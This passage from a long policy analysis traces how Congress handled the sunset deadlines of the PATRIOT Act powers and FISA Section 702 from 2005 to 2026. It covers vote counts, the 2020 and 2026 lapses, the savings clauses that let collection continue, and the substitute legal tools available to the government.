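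Opposition in the House grew from 97 votes against extending the powers in February 2010 to 153 in May 2011, two years before the Snowden leaks. But the dissent did not change the powers. Leahy complained in the Congressional Record (2011) that Congress had not refined them since 2006, and that a clean extension to 2015 would mean nine years without improvement.

### The lapse of 2015 and the stopgap of 2019

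The leaks made it much harder to extend the powers again without changes. On 13 May 2015 the House passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which renewed the three powers and ended the bulk collection of telephone records. In the Senate, Paul used procedural delays to keep the bill from passing in time, and the powers expired at the end of Sunday 31 May.

The Senate passed the House bill on Tuesday, and Obama signed it that night. Liu counts this as a one-day lapse. Watkins and Schulberg (2015), in *Senate Votes To Turn NSA Spying Back On, But With Reforms*, count two days, which is closer to the actual time. The Senate rejected amendments from senators who wanted to weaken the reforms. Passing any amendment would have sent the bill back to the House while the powers were still expired, so the lapse probably helped supporters keep the bill intact.

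The new deadline was 15 December 2019. In November, House leaders put a three-month extension in a bill to keep the government open. EFF (2019) complained that the extension appeared in a section titled "Other Matters". Guliani (2019), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, objected that members had to choose between extending the powers and shutting down the government. The vote followed party lines, with 219 Democrats and only 12 Republicans in favor, according to Causes' *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding Bill to Avoid Shutdown, Extend Surveillance Programs* (2019). Four months later, 126 House Republicans voted to renew the same powers for more than three years, so most of them must have opposed the November bill for reasons unrelated to surveillance.

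### Why the 2020 renewal failed

A dispute about a different part of FISA shaped the 2020 debate. An inspector general had found numerous errors and omissions in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, during the Russia investigation. Those wiretaps relied on FISA's ordinary surveillance power, which has no sunset. But Congress seemed bound to pass a bill renewing the three expiring provisions, and critics of the FBI tried to use it to change the permanent law as well.

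On 11 March 2020 the House passed the USA FREEDOM Reauthorization Act by 278 to 136. It would have extended the three powers to December 2023, with some new limits. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and the Republican leader, Kevin McCarthy, had negotiated the text. The Justice Department under Attorney General William Barr endorsed the bill the same day, according to Lawfare. House leaders allowed no amendments on the floor.

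Several senators in both parties thought the bill did too little to limit surveillance. Paul and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, threatened a filibuster, which would have used up time the Senate needed for its response to the coronavirus. On 12 March Trump threatened in a tweet to veto the bill. The Senate had not voted on the bill when the powers lapsed on 15 March.

The next day the Senate passed a clean extension of 77 days, to 30 May, without debate. Similar short extensions had kept the powers in force during the disputes of 2005 and 2011, but the House never took this one up. Its members left Washington on 27 March after passing a $2 trillion coronavirus relief bill. Savage (2020), in *House Departs Without Vote to Extend Expired F.B.I. Spy Tools*, reported that Pelosi's spokeswoman gave no explanation, although the Justice Department was asking for the extension. Pelosi may have wanted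 to keep pressure on the Senate to take up the House bill.

The Senate took up that bill in May and adopted an amendment from Lee and Leahy that gave outside legal experts a bigger role before the FISA Court. Another amendment, to block warrantless access to people's web browsing history, received 59 of the 60 votes it needed, according to Holland & Knight's *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27* (2020). The Senate passed the amended bill 80 to 16 on 14 May, and the House then had to vote on the changes.

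House leaders scheduled that vote for 27 May, but support for the bill collapsed first. The Justice Department said the Senate's additions would damage its ability to watch terrorists and spies, and that Barr would recommend a veto. Liz Cheney, the third-ranking House Republican, made much the same objection. Trump complained instead that officials had abused FISA in investigating his campaign. "I will quickly VETO it," he wrote in a tweet that The Intercept (2020) reproduced. Leading liberal Democrats, some of whom had been pushing for stricter limits on surveillance, also opposed the bill.

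Republican leaders now urged their members to vote no. Steny Hoyer, the House majority leader, said in a statement quoted by Reuters that the two-thirds of Republicans who had backed the bill in March now intended to oppose it. Without them, the bill would need 216 Democratic votes if every member voted. Only 152 Democrats had voted for it in March, so Pelosi would have had to win over 64 of the other 81. She withdrew the bill.

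The veto threat mattered mainly because it changed Republican votes. The House majority in March was just over two-thirds of those voting, and the Senate's, at 80 to 16, was far larger. If both majorities had held and backed the same text, Congress could have overridden a veto.

On 28 May the House voted 284 to 122 to reject the Senate's changes and ask for a conference committee, in which members of both chambers would write a single version. Even this step divided Republicans, with 73 in favor and 100 against, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 115*. The House named five negotiators, and its request reached the Senate on 1 June, but the Senate never acted on it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Calendars for December 20, 2020* (2020) still listed the request as pending, and the bill expired with that Congress two weeks later.

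Pelosi argued that some people in the Justice Department wanted no bill because they would then avoid the new protections for civil liberties. BloombergQuint's *House Scraps Surveillance Bill Vote After Veto Threat From Trump* quotes her letter to colleagues. She had an obvious interest in blaming the administration, but the department's conduct partly supports her. In March it backed both the House bill and the clean extension. In May it preferred a continued lapse to a renewal with the Senate's changes. The department could accept a lapse because a savings clause kept the old powers available for many investigations.

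The House's failure to pass the extension may also have affected the outcome. The extension would have kept the powers in force on 27 May, with three days left. Instead, they had expired more than ten weeks earlier, so no opponent of the bill had to take responsibility for ending them.

In March 2021 Liu confirmed that Congress had not reauthorized the provisions. No later revival is known, so as of December 2026 the lapse would have lasted more than six and a half years. An official statement from this year would be stronger evidence that the provisions remain lapsed.

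### Counting provisions instead of deadlines

Congress renewed the powers at nine of the ten deadlines, but the most common outcome for a provision was to become permanent. Of the seventeen provisions that faced expiry in 2005, Congress made fourteen permanent within ten weeks of the original date, and they never came up for renewal again. All seven deadlines after March 2006 concerned the other three, so a list of the later renewals omits most of the provisions.

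The three provisions that kept an end date were among the most disputed from the start, so their eventual lapse is a poor guide to what would have happened to the other fourteen if Congress had kept end dates on them.

Short extensions inflate the count as well. Five of the nine renewals lasted about three months or less, and mostly gave Congress time to finish debating. Excluding them leaves five longer-term decisions: Congress renewed the powers in 2006, 2010, 2011 and 2015, and failed to renew them in 2020. The renewal rate is then four in five instead of nine in ten. With four-year terms, the lower rate would cut a power's average life from forty years to twenty. The roving wiretap and business records powers lasted a little over eighteen years, which is close to the lower figure, but five decisions are far too few to establish a rate.

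## The Section 702 deadlines, 2007 to 2026

Section 702 and its stopgap predecessor, the Protect America Act, faced ten deadlines between them. Congress renewed the powers on time seven times and a few hours late once. It let the Protect America Act lapse in February 2008 and replaced it almost five months later. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, and Congress has not renewed it.

| Deadline | Outcome | New date | Type of bill | Votes |
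|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Feb 2008 (Protect America Act) | Renewal | 16 Feb 2008 | Clean extension | No recorded vote in either chamber |
| 16 Feb 2008 (Protect America Act) | Lapse, then replacement by Section 702 on 10 July | 31 Dec 2012 | New law (FISA Amendments Act) | House 293–129; Senate 69–28 |
| 31 Dec 2012 | Renewal | 31 Dec 2017 | Clean extension | House 301–118; Senate 73–23 |
| 31 Dec 2017 | Renewal | 19 Jan 2018 | Clean extension inside a stopgap funding bill | House 231–188; Senate 66–32 |
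| 19 Jan 2018 | Renewal | 31 Dec 2023 | Renewal with changes | House 256–164; Senate 65–34 |
| 31 Dec 2023 | Renewal | 19 Apr 2024 | Clean extension inside the annual defense authorization | Senate 87–13; House 310–118 |
| 19 Apr 2024 | Lapse of some hours, then renewal on 20 April | 20 Apr 2026 | Renewal with changes | House 273–147; Senate 60–34 |
| 20 Apr 2026 | Renewal | 30 Apr 2026 | Clean extension | House unanimous consent; Senate voice vote |
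| 30 Apr 2026 | Renewal | 12 June 2026 | Clean extension | Senate unanimous consent; House 261–111 |
| 12 June 2026 | Lapse | None | A long-term renewal and a clean extension, both unsuccessful | Senate 47–52 on taking up the renewal; House 198–218 on the extension |

Unlike most of the PATRIOT Act's expiring provisions, Section 702 never became permanent. The Congressional Research Service notes that every renewal included a new sunset date.

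### The Protect America Act and its replacement

Congress passed the Protect America Act in early August 2007, by 60 to 28 in the Senate and 227 to 183 in the House. It let the Attorney General authorize collection from targets reasonably believed to be abroad, for up to a year at a time. The FISA Court had only a small role. It reviewed the government's procedures for avoiding purely domestic messages, and had to approve them unless it found the government's judgment that they were reasonable "clearly erroneous".

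The act's 180 days ended on 1 February 2008 with no replacement ready, so Congress extended it by 15 days. The main dispute was about telephone companies that had helped the Bush administration with surveillance outside FISA. Customers were suing them, and the administration wanted the new law to block the lawsuits. On 12 February the Senate passed a replacement that protected the companies, but House leaders would not accept it and proposed extending the old law by another 21 days. President Bush threatened to veto any further short extension, and the House rejected the proposal, 191 to 229.

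Bush had described these powers as essential to preventing attacks, yet he risked a lapse rather than give the House three more weeks. The risk was limited because authorizations already issued under the act stayed valid until their own expiry dates. The earliest dated from August 2007, so none would run out before August 2008, which made that month the practical deadline rather than the date in the statute. Congress finished the replacement about a month early, on 9 July, and the new law protected the companies, as Bush had wanted.

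### Renewals from 2012 to 2024

In September 2012 the House passed a five-year extension of Section 702 without changes to the law. The Senate waited until the last days of December. Supporters warned that any amendment would send the bill back to the House with almost no time left, and senators rejected every amendment, including one from Leahy to move the next deadline up to 2015. During the PATRIOT Act lapse of 2015, similar time pressure protected a bill that contained reforms. Time pressure therefore seems to favor whatever text has already passed one chamber.

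The next renewal was closer. In December 2017, Congress extended the deadline by 19 days in a stopgap funding bill, and in January the House approved a renewal of almost six years. Senators Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Rand Paul led a filibuster. Supporters of the renewal ended it three days before the new deadline, with exactly the 60 votes they needed.

In December 2023 House Republicans had two rival bills. The Judiciary Committee's bill required a warrant for most U.S.-person queries, and the Intelligence Committee's did not. Speaker Mike Johnson could not unite his party behind either, so Congress used the annual defense authorization to extend Section 702 to April 2024 without changes. The lopsided votes on that bill are poor evidence of support for Section 702 because, as with the 2009 defense appropriations act, the extension was only one part of the bill.

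When Section 702 came up for renewal in April 2024, 19 Republicans helped block a five-year extension on a procedural vote. Speaker Johnson then cut the term to two years. The shorter term appealed to Republicans who hoped that Trump would be president by the next deadline and could reshape the law. An amendment to require warrants failed on a 212 to 212 tie, and the House passed the bill the same day. The Senate passed it just after the deadline, midnight at the end of 19 April, and President Biden signed it later on 20 April.

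Section 702 came up for renewal in 2026 because the concession that rescued the 2024 bill shortened its term from five years to two. A five-year term would have put the next deadline in April 2029, after Trump's second term. House support had also weakened since the earlier votes. About 69 percent of members voting backed the 2008 law and 72 percent the 2012 extension, but only 61 percent backed the 2018 renewal and 65 percent the 2024 renewal.

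### The failed plans of April 2026

Trump and senior officials wanted an 18-month extension with no changes. A group of House Republicans wanted a warrant requirement for FBI searches for Americans' information, and limits on government purchases of such information from companies. Roll Call's *Late-night votes scuttle House push on surveillance authority* (2026) reports that the party's leaders put off a vote on Wednesday 15 April, abandoned another on Thursday afternoon, then called members back late that night to consider a new five-year version.

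The five-year text created criminal penalties for willful unauthorized searches and required new procedures to give members of Congress and their staff access to FISA Court proceedings. Its warrant clause provided only that the government "may seek a warrant" or another order based on probable cause. Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, called the clause meaningless because it did not change the law. Other Democrats complained that they had no time to read the text.

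The House rejected the five-year amendment by 200 to 220, then rejected the rule for the 18-month bill by 197 to 228. A rule sets the terms of debate, and members usually vote on it by party, whatever they think of the bill. Because the rule failed, the House never voted on the 18-month extension itself. The 228 votes overstate the opposition to the extension, since many Democrats would have opposed any Republican rule. But the defeat showed that Johnson could not count on his own party to bring a bill to the floor.

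After two in the morning on Friday 17 April, the House agreed by unanimous consent to extend Section 702 to 30 April. The Senate approved the extension by voice vote a few hours later (McDaniel 2026, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*). Trump signed it on Saturday (Kim 2026, *Trump Signs FISA Extension Bill Into Law, White House Says*).

On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal, 235 to 191. The bill included limited new rules for searches and prison terms for deliberate misuse, but no warrant requirement. The Public's Radio's *House extends a controversial spy tool* reported that 42 Democrats voted for it and 22 Republicans against. If those 42 had voted no, the bill would have failed, 193 to 233. Johnson therefore depended on Democrats to pass a surveillance bill for a Republican president.

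House leaders had agreed to merge the renewal with an unrelated ban on a Federal Reserve digital currency to satisfy Republican hardliners. That ruined its chances in the Senate, where the majority leader, John Thune, said the combined bill would be "very, very hard" to pass (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026).

The Senate sent back a clean extension instead, less than 24 hours after the House vote. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) reports that senators passed it by unanimous consent. The House approved it on 30 April by 261 to 111, hours before the deadline. The enacted text (U.S. Congress, 2026) moved the deadline 43 days, from 30 April to 12 June, though news reports called it a 45-day extension.

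Congress now had six weeks to agree on a longer renewal. Michigan Public's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) suggested that Republicans might work with Democrats on a broader reform. By the start of June there were signs of a deal. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had floated a three-year extension, and supporters hoped that Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, would back it.

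### Pulte's appointment and the lapse

On Tuesday 2 June, Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting Director of National Intelligence after Tulsi Gabbard stepped down. Pulte ran the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and had no background in intelligence. There he had sent the Justice Department referrals alleging mortgage fraud by several people whom Trump saw as enemies. Under the law on vacancies, he could have led the intelligence agencies for at least 210 days without a Senate vote.

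Democrats who had long defended Section 702 now said they would let it lapse. Warner argued that Pulte had already used confidential information as a weapon at the mortgage agencies. Himes, Warner's counterpart in the House, said Pulte could in theory search the collected messages for information about Americans, and compared this to "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old". These members had accepted searches without warrants because they trusted the internal rules and the people in charge, and Pulte's appointment undermined that trust.

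In the first test, early on Friday 5 June, the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up a long-term renewal. Seven Republicans joined the Democrats in opposing the motion, and one Democrat, John Fetterman, voted to proceed, according to Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026). If all seven Republicans had voted yes, the total of 54 would have been enough to begin work on the bill but six short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, so the renewal could not have passed without more Democrats.

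Trump said Pulte would not be the permanent director, but this did not satisfy Democrats. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, demanded that Trump reverse the appointment before talks could resume.

On 11 June the House voted on a clean extension of just under three weeks, to 2 July. It needed a two-thirds majority because House leaders had brought it up under the fast procedure that avoids a vote on a rule, the step that had defeated them in April (DeCamp, *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*, 2026). The extension lost by 198 to 218, short of even a simple majority. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that seven Democrats voted for it and 19 Republicans against. Jeffries called it a "show vote" that Republican leaders knew they would lose.

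A few hours later, Trump announced that he would nominate Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as permanent director, but he still intended Pulte to fill the job briefly. The House had already left for recess, and Section 702 lapsed at the end of the next day.

The votes support the view that Pulte's appointment caused the lapse. On 30 April the House approved a clean short extension with 261 votes. Republicans had won only 220 seats in 2024, so about forty or more of those votes must have come from Democrats. Six weeks later, only seven Democrats supported a clean extension less than half as long. Republican support hardly changed over this period. Non-Democrats cast some 193 votes for the three-year bill and 191 for the June extension.

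The appointment would not have blocked the extension without the older dispute about privacy. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, said he and the other Republican opponents had voted no because the bill lacked a warrant requirement. If all 19 had voted yes on 11 June, the extension would have had a majority of 217 to 199. House leaders could then have passed it under ordinary procedure, if the same members also supported the rule bringing it to the floor. The two groups opposed the bill for different reasons, so a concession to one would not have ended the other's objections.

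The headline of Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) instead blames Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill that he could not pass. Trump was pressing Congress for that bill, the SAVE America Act, which would impose stricter identification rules on voters, but his demand for it doesn't explain the June vote very well. The extension that the House rejected on 11 June changed only the expiry date, and Democrats said they opposed it because of Pulte.

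Many of those involved also thought a lapse would do little harm. In March, the FISA Court had approved a certification that allowed collection to continue for a year. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, expected the program to continue. In Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, said the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could avoid. Members could therefore use the vote to protest against Pulte without stopping collection. Because collection did not stop that night, the lapse is weaker evidence that Congress will end a security power.

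### The defense bill after the elections

Supporters hoped to revive Section 702 through the annual defense authorization, which Congress normally has to pass and which had included the extension of December 2023. But this year's bill was unusually contentious even before anyone added surveillance to it. The House passed it on 22 July by only 216 to 212, because Democrats objected to Trump's war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that House leaders also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act before sending the bill to the Senate.

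In November the Democrats won both chambers, which gave supporters of Section 702 a reason to hurry. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, described the plan to renew it through the defense bill to Politico, but Baratta noted that the Democrats who favored renewal had not committed to this method. Warner and Himes, who was in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, both wanted a vote before the end of the year, though. The Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the director of the CIA wrote to Congress that delay would endanger the lives of people at home and troops abroad.

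Opponents organized against the plan just as quickly. More than 25 civil society groups, including EFF, sent Congress a joint letter on 12 November. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (2026) reported that the groups asked Congress to keep the renewal out of must-pass bills. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform, and he opposed any renewal before January without major changes. Waiting appealed to him because the next Congress would probably be friendlier and collection would continue in the meantime.

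Pulte had left by then. Sledge describes his time in charge as brief and the collapse in Democratic support as temporary. If his appointment had been the only obstacle, Congress might have renewed the power soon after he left, but it had not done so by November. That suggests the dispute over warrants had become a serious obstacle in its own right, although the election campaign and the continuing collection also gave members reasons to delay.

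On 18 November the defense bill was still with a House-Senate conference committee, and negotiators had not decided whether to include Section 702. On 4 December, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, an article by the anoni.net community (2026), still treated the question as open. No renewal is known as of 5 December.

### Counting both records together

The PATRIOT Act powers and Section 702, with its predecessor, have faced twenty deadlines. How often Congress "renewed" depends on what one counts.

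| What is counted | Continued | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines that Congress met on time | 15 | 20 | 75% |
| Deadlines, including renewals up to two days late | 17 | 20 | 85% |
| Deadlines, also including the 2008 replacement | 18 | 20 | 90% |
| Deadlines, leaving out extensions of less than four months | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| Provisions now permanent | 14 | 18 | 78% |
| Provisions still in force among those that kept an end date | 0 | 4 | 0% |
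| Years in force since the first expiry date, all provisions | 349 | 370 | 94% |
| Years in force since the first expiry date, provisions that kept an end date | 56 | 77 | 73% |

The 90 percent figure is the most generous count by deadline, and much of it comes from short extensions. At ten of the twenty deadlines, five for each set of powers, Congress passed an extension of less than four months. It met only five of the other ten deadlines, which called for a longer-term decision. It was late in renewing the powers in 2008, 2015 and 2024, and did not renew them in 2020 or 2026.

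From 2006 to 2012 Congress made five longer decisions, four on time and one late. In the five since then, it renewed on time once (in 2018), renewed late twice, and did not renew twice. An average over the whole period therefore overstates how readily Congress has renewed these powers in the past decade. Five decisions are too few to establish a trend, but they do not fit the old expectation of near-automatic renewal.

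Of the eighteen provisions considered here, the seventeen that faced expiry in 2005 plus Section 702, fourteen are permanent and four have expired. None remains in force subject to periodic renewal, which is what a sunset clause is supposed to achieve. This is partly because the powers that kept an end date were among the most disputed. The four expiries occurred on only two occasions, since the three PATRIOT Act powers lapsed together. Section 702 was also part of a larger title of FISA, all of which expired with it. Counting Sections 702 to 705 separately would lower the permanent share to 14 of 21, or 67 percent.

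Congress originally gave the roving wiretap and business records powers a little over four years, and they lasted more than eighteen. Section 702 had an initial term of four and a half years and lasted almost eighteen. A legislator who voted for either law because it was temporary got a power that lasted about four times as long as the text provided. All three powers eventually expired, but collection under Section 702 has not yet stopped.

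Lapses differ even more in length. Congress ended the 2024 lapse within a day, the 2015 lapse after two days, and the 2008 lapse after 145 days. The 2020 lapse has lasted more than six and a half years and looks permanent. The current lapse of Section 702 is harder to classify. It reached 176 days on 5 December 2026, longer than the 2008 lapse, but in 2008 Congress acted only when the remaining authorizations were close to running out. The equivalent date this time is 17 March 2027. If Congress restores the power by then, the most generous count by deadline will rise to 19 of 20, and the PATRIOT Act powers will be the only ones in this record that Congress allowed to end permanently.

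## What continues after a power expires

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continued because Congress had included a savings clause when it created the power in 2008. Under that clause, any existing order, authorization or directive "shall continue in effect until the date of the expiration" of that document. The government cannot get new approvals during the lapse.

### The Section 702 clause, step by step

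All of Title VII of FISA, which contains Section 702, expired on 12 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service explains that Title VII still applies to any order or directive that was in effect on that date, and that the FISA Court still oversees those orders and directives. The court approved the current certification on 17 March 2026, according to *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), a briefing from the Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants stricter limits on the program. An approval can last up to a year, so this one runs out on 17 March 2027. The government's directives to American communications companies also remain in force. The rules on searching for Americans' messages should therefore continue to bind the agencies.

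After the power expires, companies keep their immunity from lawsuits for turning over messages under an existing directive, and they can still challenge a directive before the FISA Court. The government can still ask the court to compel a company to comply, and the court can hold the company in contempt if it disobeys.

*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* suggests that the government might apply for a new certification when the current one expires. The court probably could not approve one while Section 702 remains repealed, because the clause preserves only documents that already existed. The exact end date is slightly less certain. Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, a law firm's note for communications companies, counts a directive's year from the day it is issued, so a directive issued in May 2026 might outlast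 the March certification. The Congressional Research Service instead counts from the court's order.

The clause gave the program another 278 days after the lapse. The government can partly control the length of this period by choosing when to submit a certification. If it gets approval just before the statute expires, it can collect for almost another year. In 2026 the approval came 34 days before the deadline that then applied, 20 April. A lapse in April would have left nearly eleven months of protected collection, but two short extensions delayed the lapse and shortened that period by almost two months.

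Defense One's *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday* (2026) raised the question of whether agencies may add new targets during the lapse. Under Section 702, agencies choose targets without going back to a judge, so the natural reading is that an approved certification still lets them add new ones. If the clause covered only people who were already targets on 12 June, collection would shrink as those people changed accounts or lost their intelligence value. No public ruling has settled the question.

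The program is running through what may be its last year on an approval that the public cannot read. In April, senators allowed the extension to June after securing a deal to declassify a FISA Court opinion within 15 days, but the March order was still unpublished on 4 December. Wyden (2026) told colleagues in a letter that a March opinion of the court had found "major compliance problems", but outsiders cannot check the approval against that claim.

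### Yahoo's challenge in 2008

The FISA Court has ruled on a savings clause once before. Yahoo refused to comply with a directive that the government had issued under the Protect America Act, a stopgap law, and the government asked the court to compel the company. The act expired in February 2008, before the court ruled, so the court had to decide whether it could still enforce the directive.

Congress had provided in the act that directives would remain in effect "until their expiration" and that the act's own rules would continue to govern the collection. The court concluded that this language preserved the directives and its authority over them, including its power to enforce them, and it ordered Yahoo to comply. Yahoo appealed to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review and lost. According to Liu, the appeal court held that surveillance of people reasonably believed to be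 abroad falls under an exception to the warrant requirement. It did not discuss whether the lower court had kept its authority after the lapse.

The only ruling on the savings clause comes from the lower court and concerns an earlier version of the clause. The current version gives a company even less basis for a challenge. The Brennan Center notes that Congress strengthened the clause after the Yahoo ruling, and it now expressly continues the companies' immunity. The Congressional Research Service, which takes no side on renewal, also reads it as keeping directives enforceable.

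### Whether companies would refuse

Officials have nonetheless worried that companies would stop cooperating. Press Herald reported that as the April 2024 deadline approached, officials began to hear that providers planned to stop complying unless Congress renewed Section 702. Congress missed the deadline, and Demand Progress, a group that campaigns against warrantless surveillance, points out that no provider was publicly reported to have stopped complying. That is weak evidence, because the lapse lasted only a few hours over a weekend and a refusal could easily have stayed secret. The present lapse is a better test because it has lasted almost six months, and collection continues.

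The penalty for refusing is $250,000 a day or more. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center said in NPR's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* that the FISA Court has 30 days to resolve a challenge and would probably need less. At $250,000 a day, 30 days of fines would total $7.5 million, which a company the size of Microsoft could easily afford. A company might not pay that much, since, according to the Congressional Research Service, it is held in contempt only if it disobeys the court's order.

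A large company could therefore perhaps hold out for a few weeks without paying much in fines, but it would have little to gain. Immunity covers a company that obeys a valid directive, and the Yahoo ruling suggests that a refusal would fail. The most realistic danger is that the government could lose some intelligence during those weeks.

### The PATRIOT Act clause has no fixed end

The savings clause for the three powers that lapsed in March 2020 preserves them for any investigation that began before 15 March 2020, and for any offense that began or occurred before that date. The government can still apply for new orders in these cases.

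If the FBI opened an investigation of a foreign spy service in 2015 and never closed it, it could still ask the FISA Court in 2030 for "any tangible thing" relevant to that investigation. It could also use the expired power in a new investigation opened in 2030 into an offense committed in 2019. Liu gives a similar example for the lone wolf provision. A foreigner who engaged in international terrorism before the expiry date still counts as a lone wolf if the government applies for an order after that date.

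Every document that the Section 702 clause protects has its own expiry date. The PATRIOT Act clause instead protects a category of cases, some of which may stay open for decades. Investigators may also have some room to treat a new suspect as part of an old case, especially if the case concerns a whole organization.

For other cases, the law has returned to its October 2001 wording, with the old limits on business records. A new roving wiretap order can no longer require unnamed companies to help. Liu notes that a FISA order may still omit the phone line or place if it is unknown, but this is of little use when the order can't require help from whichever company turns out to run the line.

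### Business records orders after 2020

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes yearly counts of FISA orders. Its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) gives the counts for the business records power and for pen registers, which record the numbers or addresses a target contacts but not the content of the communications.

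| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business records orders | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Estimated targets of those orders | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers collected | 5,421 | 63,260 | 268,369 |
| Pen register orders | 0 | 1 | 1 |

ODNI identified no business records orders outside the exception for older investigations and offenses, so all seventeen orders in these three years appear to have used the power that expired in 2020. There are no known orders under the narrower power that replaced it, perhaps because it covers too few businesses to be useful, or because investigators could get what they needed through old cases or other tools.

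The number of orders is also a poor measure of how many people they affect. Orders fell by half between 2023 and 2025, but the number of identifiers collected rose almost fiftyfold, to about 89,000 per order. The count includes the phone numbers and addresses of everyone in contact with a target. Congress banned bulk collection in 2015 and required each order to use a specific search term, but the term does not have to identify a person. It can be a street address, for example. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), two of the three applications in 2025 used a term that did not identify an individual, an account or a personal device. The department does not say which terms it used, so it is unclear whether they account for the large number of identifiers.

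The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a research center associated with the University of Pennsylvania, reports that use of the power fell by nearly 90 percent within five years. It attributes the decline to the narrower law after the lapse and the end of a separate program for collecting call records. But the NSA had suspended that program and deleted the records in August 2019, seven months before the lapse.

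Use of pen registers fell even more steeply than use of the business records power, although the pen register power has had no expiry date since 2006. ODNI's report for 2020 counted 34 orders in 2018, 22 in 2019 and 15 in 2020, and there was only one in 2025. Something other than a sunset caused that decline. It may also have reduced business records orders, so the lapse could be responsible for much less than the 90 percent drop.

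The counts show that the government still uses the expired power, though rarely. The Justice Department's report of 29 April 2026 also confirms that the 2020 lapse is still in effect. It describes the business records law as having reverted to its 1998 wording, except for the older investigations and offenses.

### What the government could use instead

If Congress has not restored Section 702 when the certification expires, the main legal substitute will be the individual FISA order. Many current targets would not meet its legal test, and the difference in scale is just as serious a problem. ODNI estimated that Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025. That year, the government targeted between 500 and 999 people with individual orders for electronic surveillance, less than 0.3 percent of the Section 702 total.

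Getting these orders also takes work, because the Attorney General must approve each application and the court normally expects a draft at least seven days before it considers the matter. In 2025 the court received 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches. According to its administrators, it modified 82 of the proposed orders, denied 15 in part and denied three applications in full.

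In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorize surveillance first and apply to the court afterwards. *The FISA Section 702 Lapse “Going Dark” Myth* (Eddington, 2026) lists this power among the reasons a lapse would do little harm. The Attorney General must notify a judge at once and file the application within seven days, and the facts must already be strong enough to justify an ordinary order. The procedure therefore lets surveillance start sooner, but it does not allow surveillance of targets who fail the legal test. Another provision lets the president, acting through the Attorney General, authorize surveillance for up to a year without a court order. It covers communications channels that only foreign powers use and technical signals from property that they openly control. The surveillance must have no substantial likelihood of picking up Americans' messages.

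Eddington, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, gives more weight to Executive Order 12333, the presidential directive that governs most of the NSA's collection abroad. The order does not depend on Section 702 and has no sunset, but it does not let agencies compel an American company to hand over a customer's email. They would have to intercept the message overseas, which may be harder or impossible if it is well encrypted in transit.

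Some substitutes provide records rather than messages. The FBI can use national security letters to demand telephone, banking or credit records without a judge's approval. It made 29,203 requests this way in 2025, compared with three business records orders. Agencies can also buy personal information from data brokers, companies that collect and resell it. The civil society groups opposing the Section 702 renewal want Congress to restrict this practice, which they call the data broker loophole. An agency can learn a good deal about people from these purchases, but a broker is unlikely to sell a particular foreign official's private emails.

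Together these tools would allow foreign intelligence collection to continue, but they would not replace Section 702. Eddington is right that the government could still watch known terrorists, because they are the easiest targets to justify to a court. It would have more trouble monitoring foreigners who have useful information but are not agents of a foreign power, especially those whose messages it can get only from an American company.

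### The proposal for an executive order

A week before the June lapse, the Republican chairmen of the Senate Intelligence and Judiciary Committees suggested another way to fill the gap. In a letter dated 5 June, Cotton and Grassley (2026) asked Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and national security adviser, to have the intelligence agencies list every target on whom they might lose valuable information. They then wanted the agencies to look for other lawful ways to collect it and, "if necessary", draft a new executive order to remedy the gap "in a lawful and constitutional manner".

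Laperruque (2026), in *Stop the FISA Fearmongering and Allow Fair Votes on Reforms*, objected that Section 702 is especially valuable because it can compel American companies. He argued that a president who claimed that power by executive order would violate the separation of powers, particularly after Congress had declined to renew it. He also found the letter inconsistent because it implied that companies might ignore a statute with a clear savings clause yet obey an executive order of doubtful legality.

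Cotton and Grassley asked for a lawful order and did not propose compelling companies. A directive that only rearranged collection abroad would raise fewer objections but leave most of the gap unfilled. An order's legal basis would be weaker the more it replaced what Section 702 did inside the United States.

A president who claims inherent power to conduct surveillance could make any sunset on it meaningless, and might act in secret, as the Bush administration did when it collected communications outside FISA. In June 2020, after that year's lapse, Senators Lee and Leahy asked the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence whether the executive branch was relying on secret claims of inherent power to continue surveillance. In September, two campaign groups said in a statement carried by Common Dreams (2020) that the senators still had no answer. The lack of an answer shows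 how hard it can be for members of Congress to confirm that a lapse has taken effect, though it doesn't show that any such surveillance took place. As of 5 December 2026, no public executive order replacing Section 702 is known.

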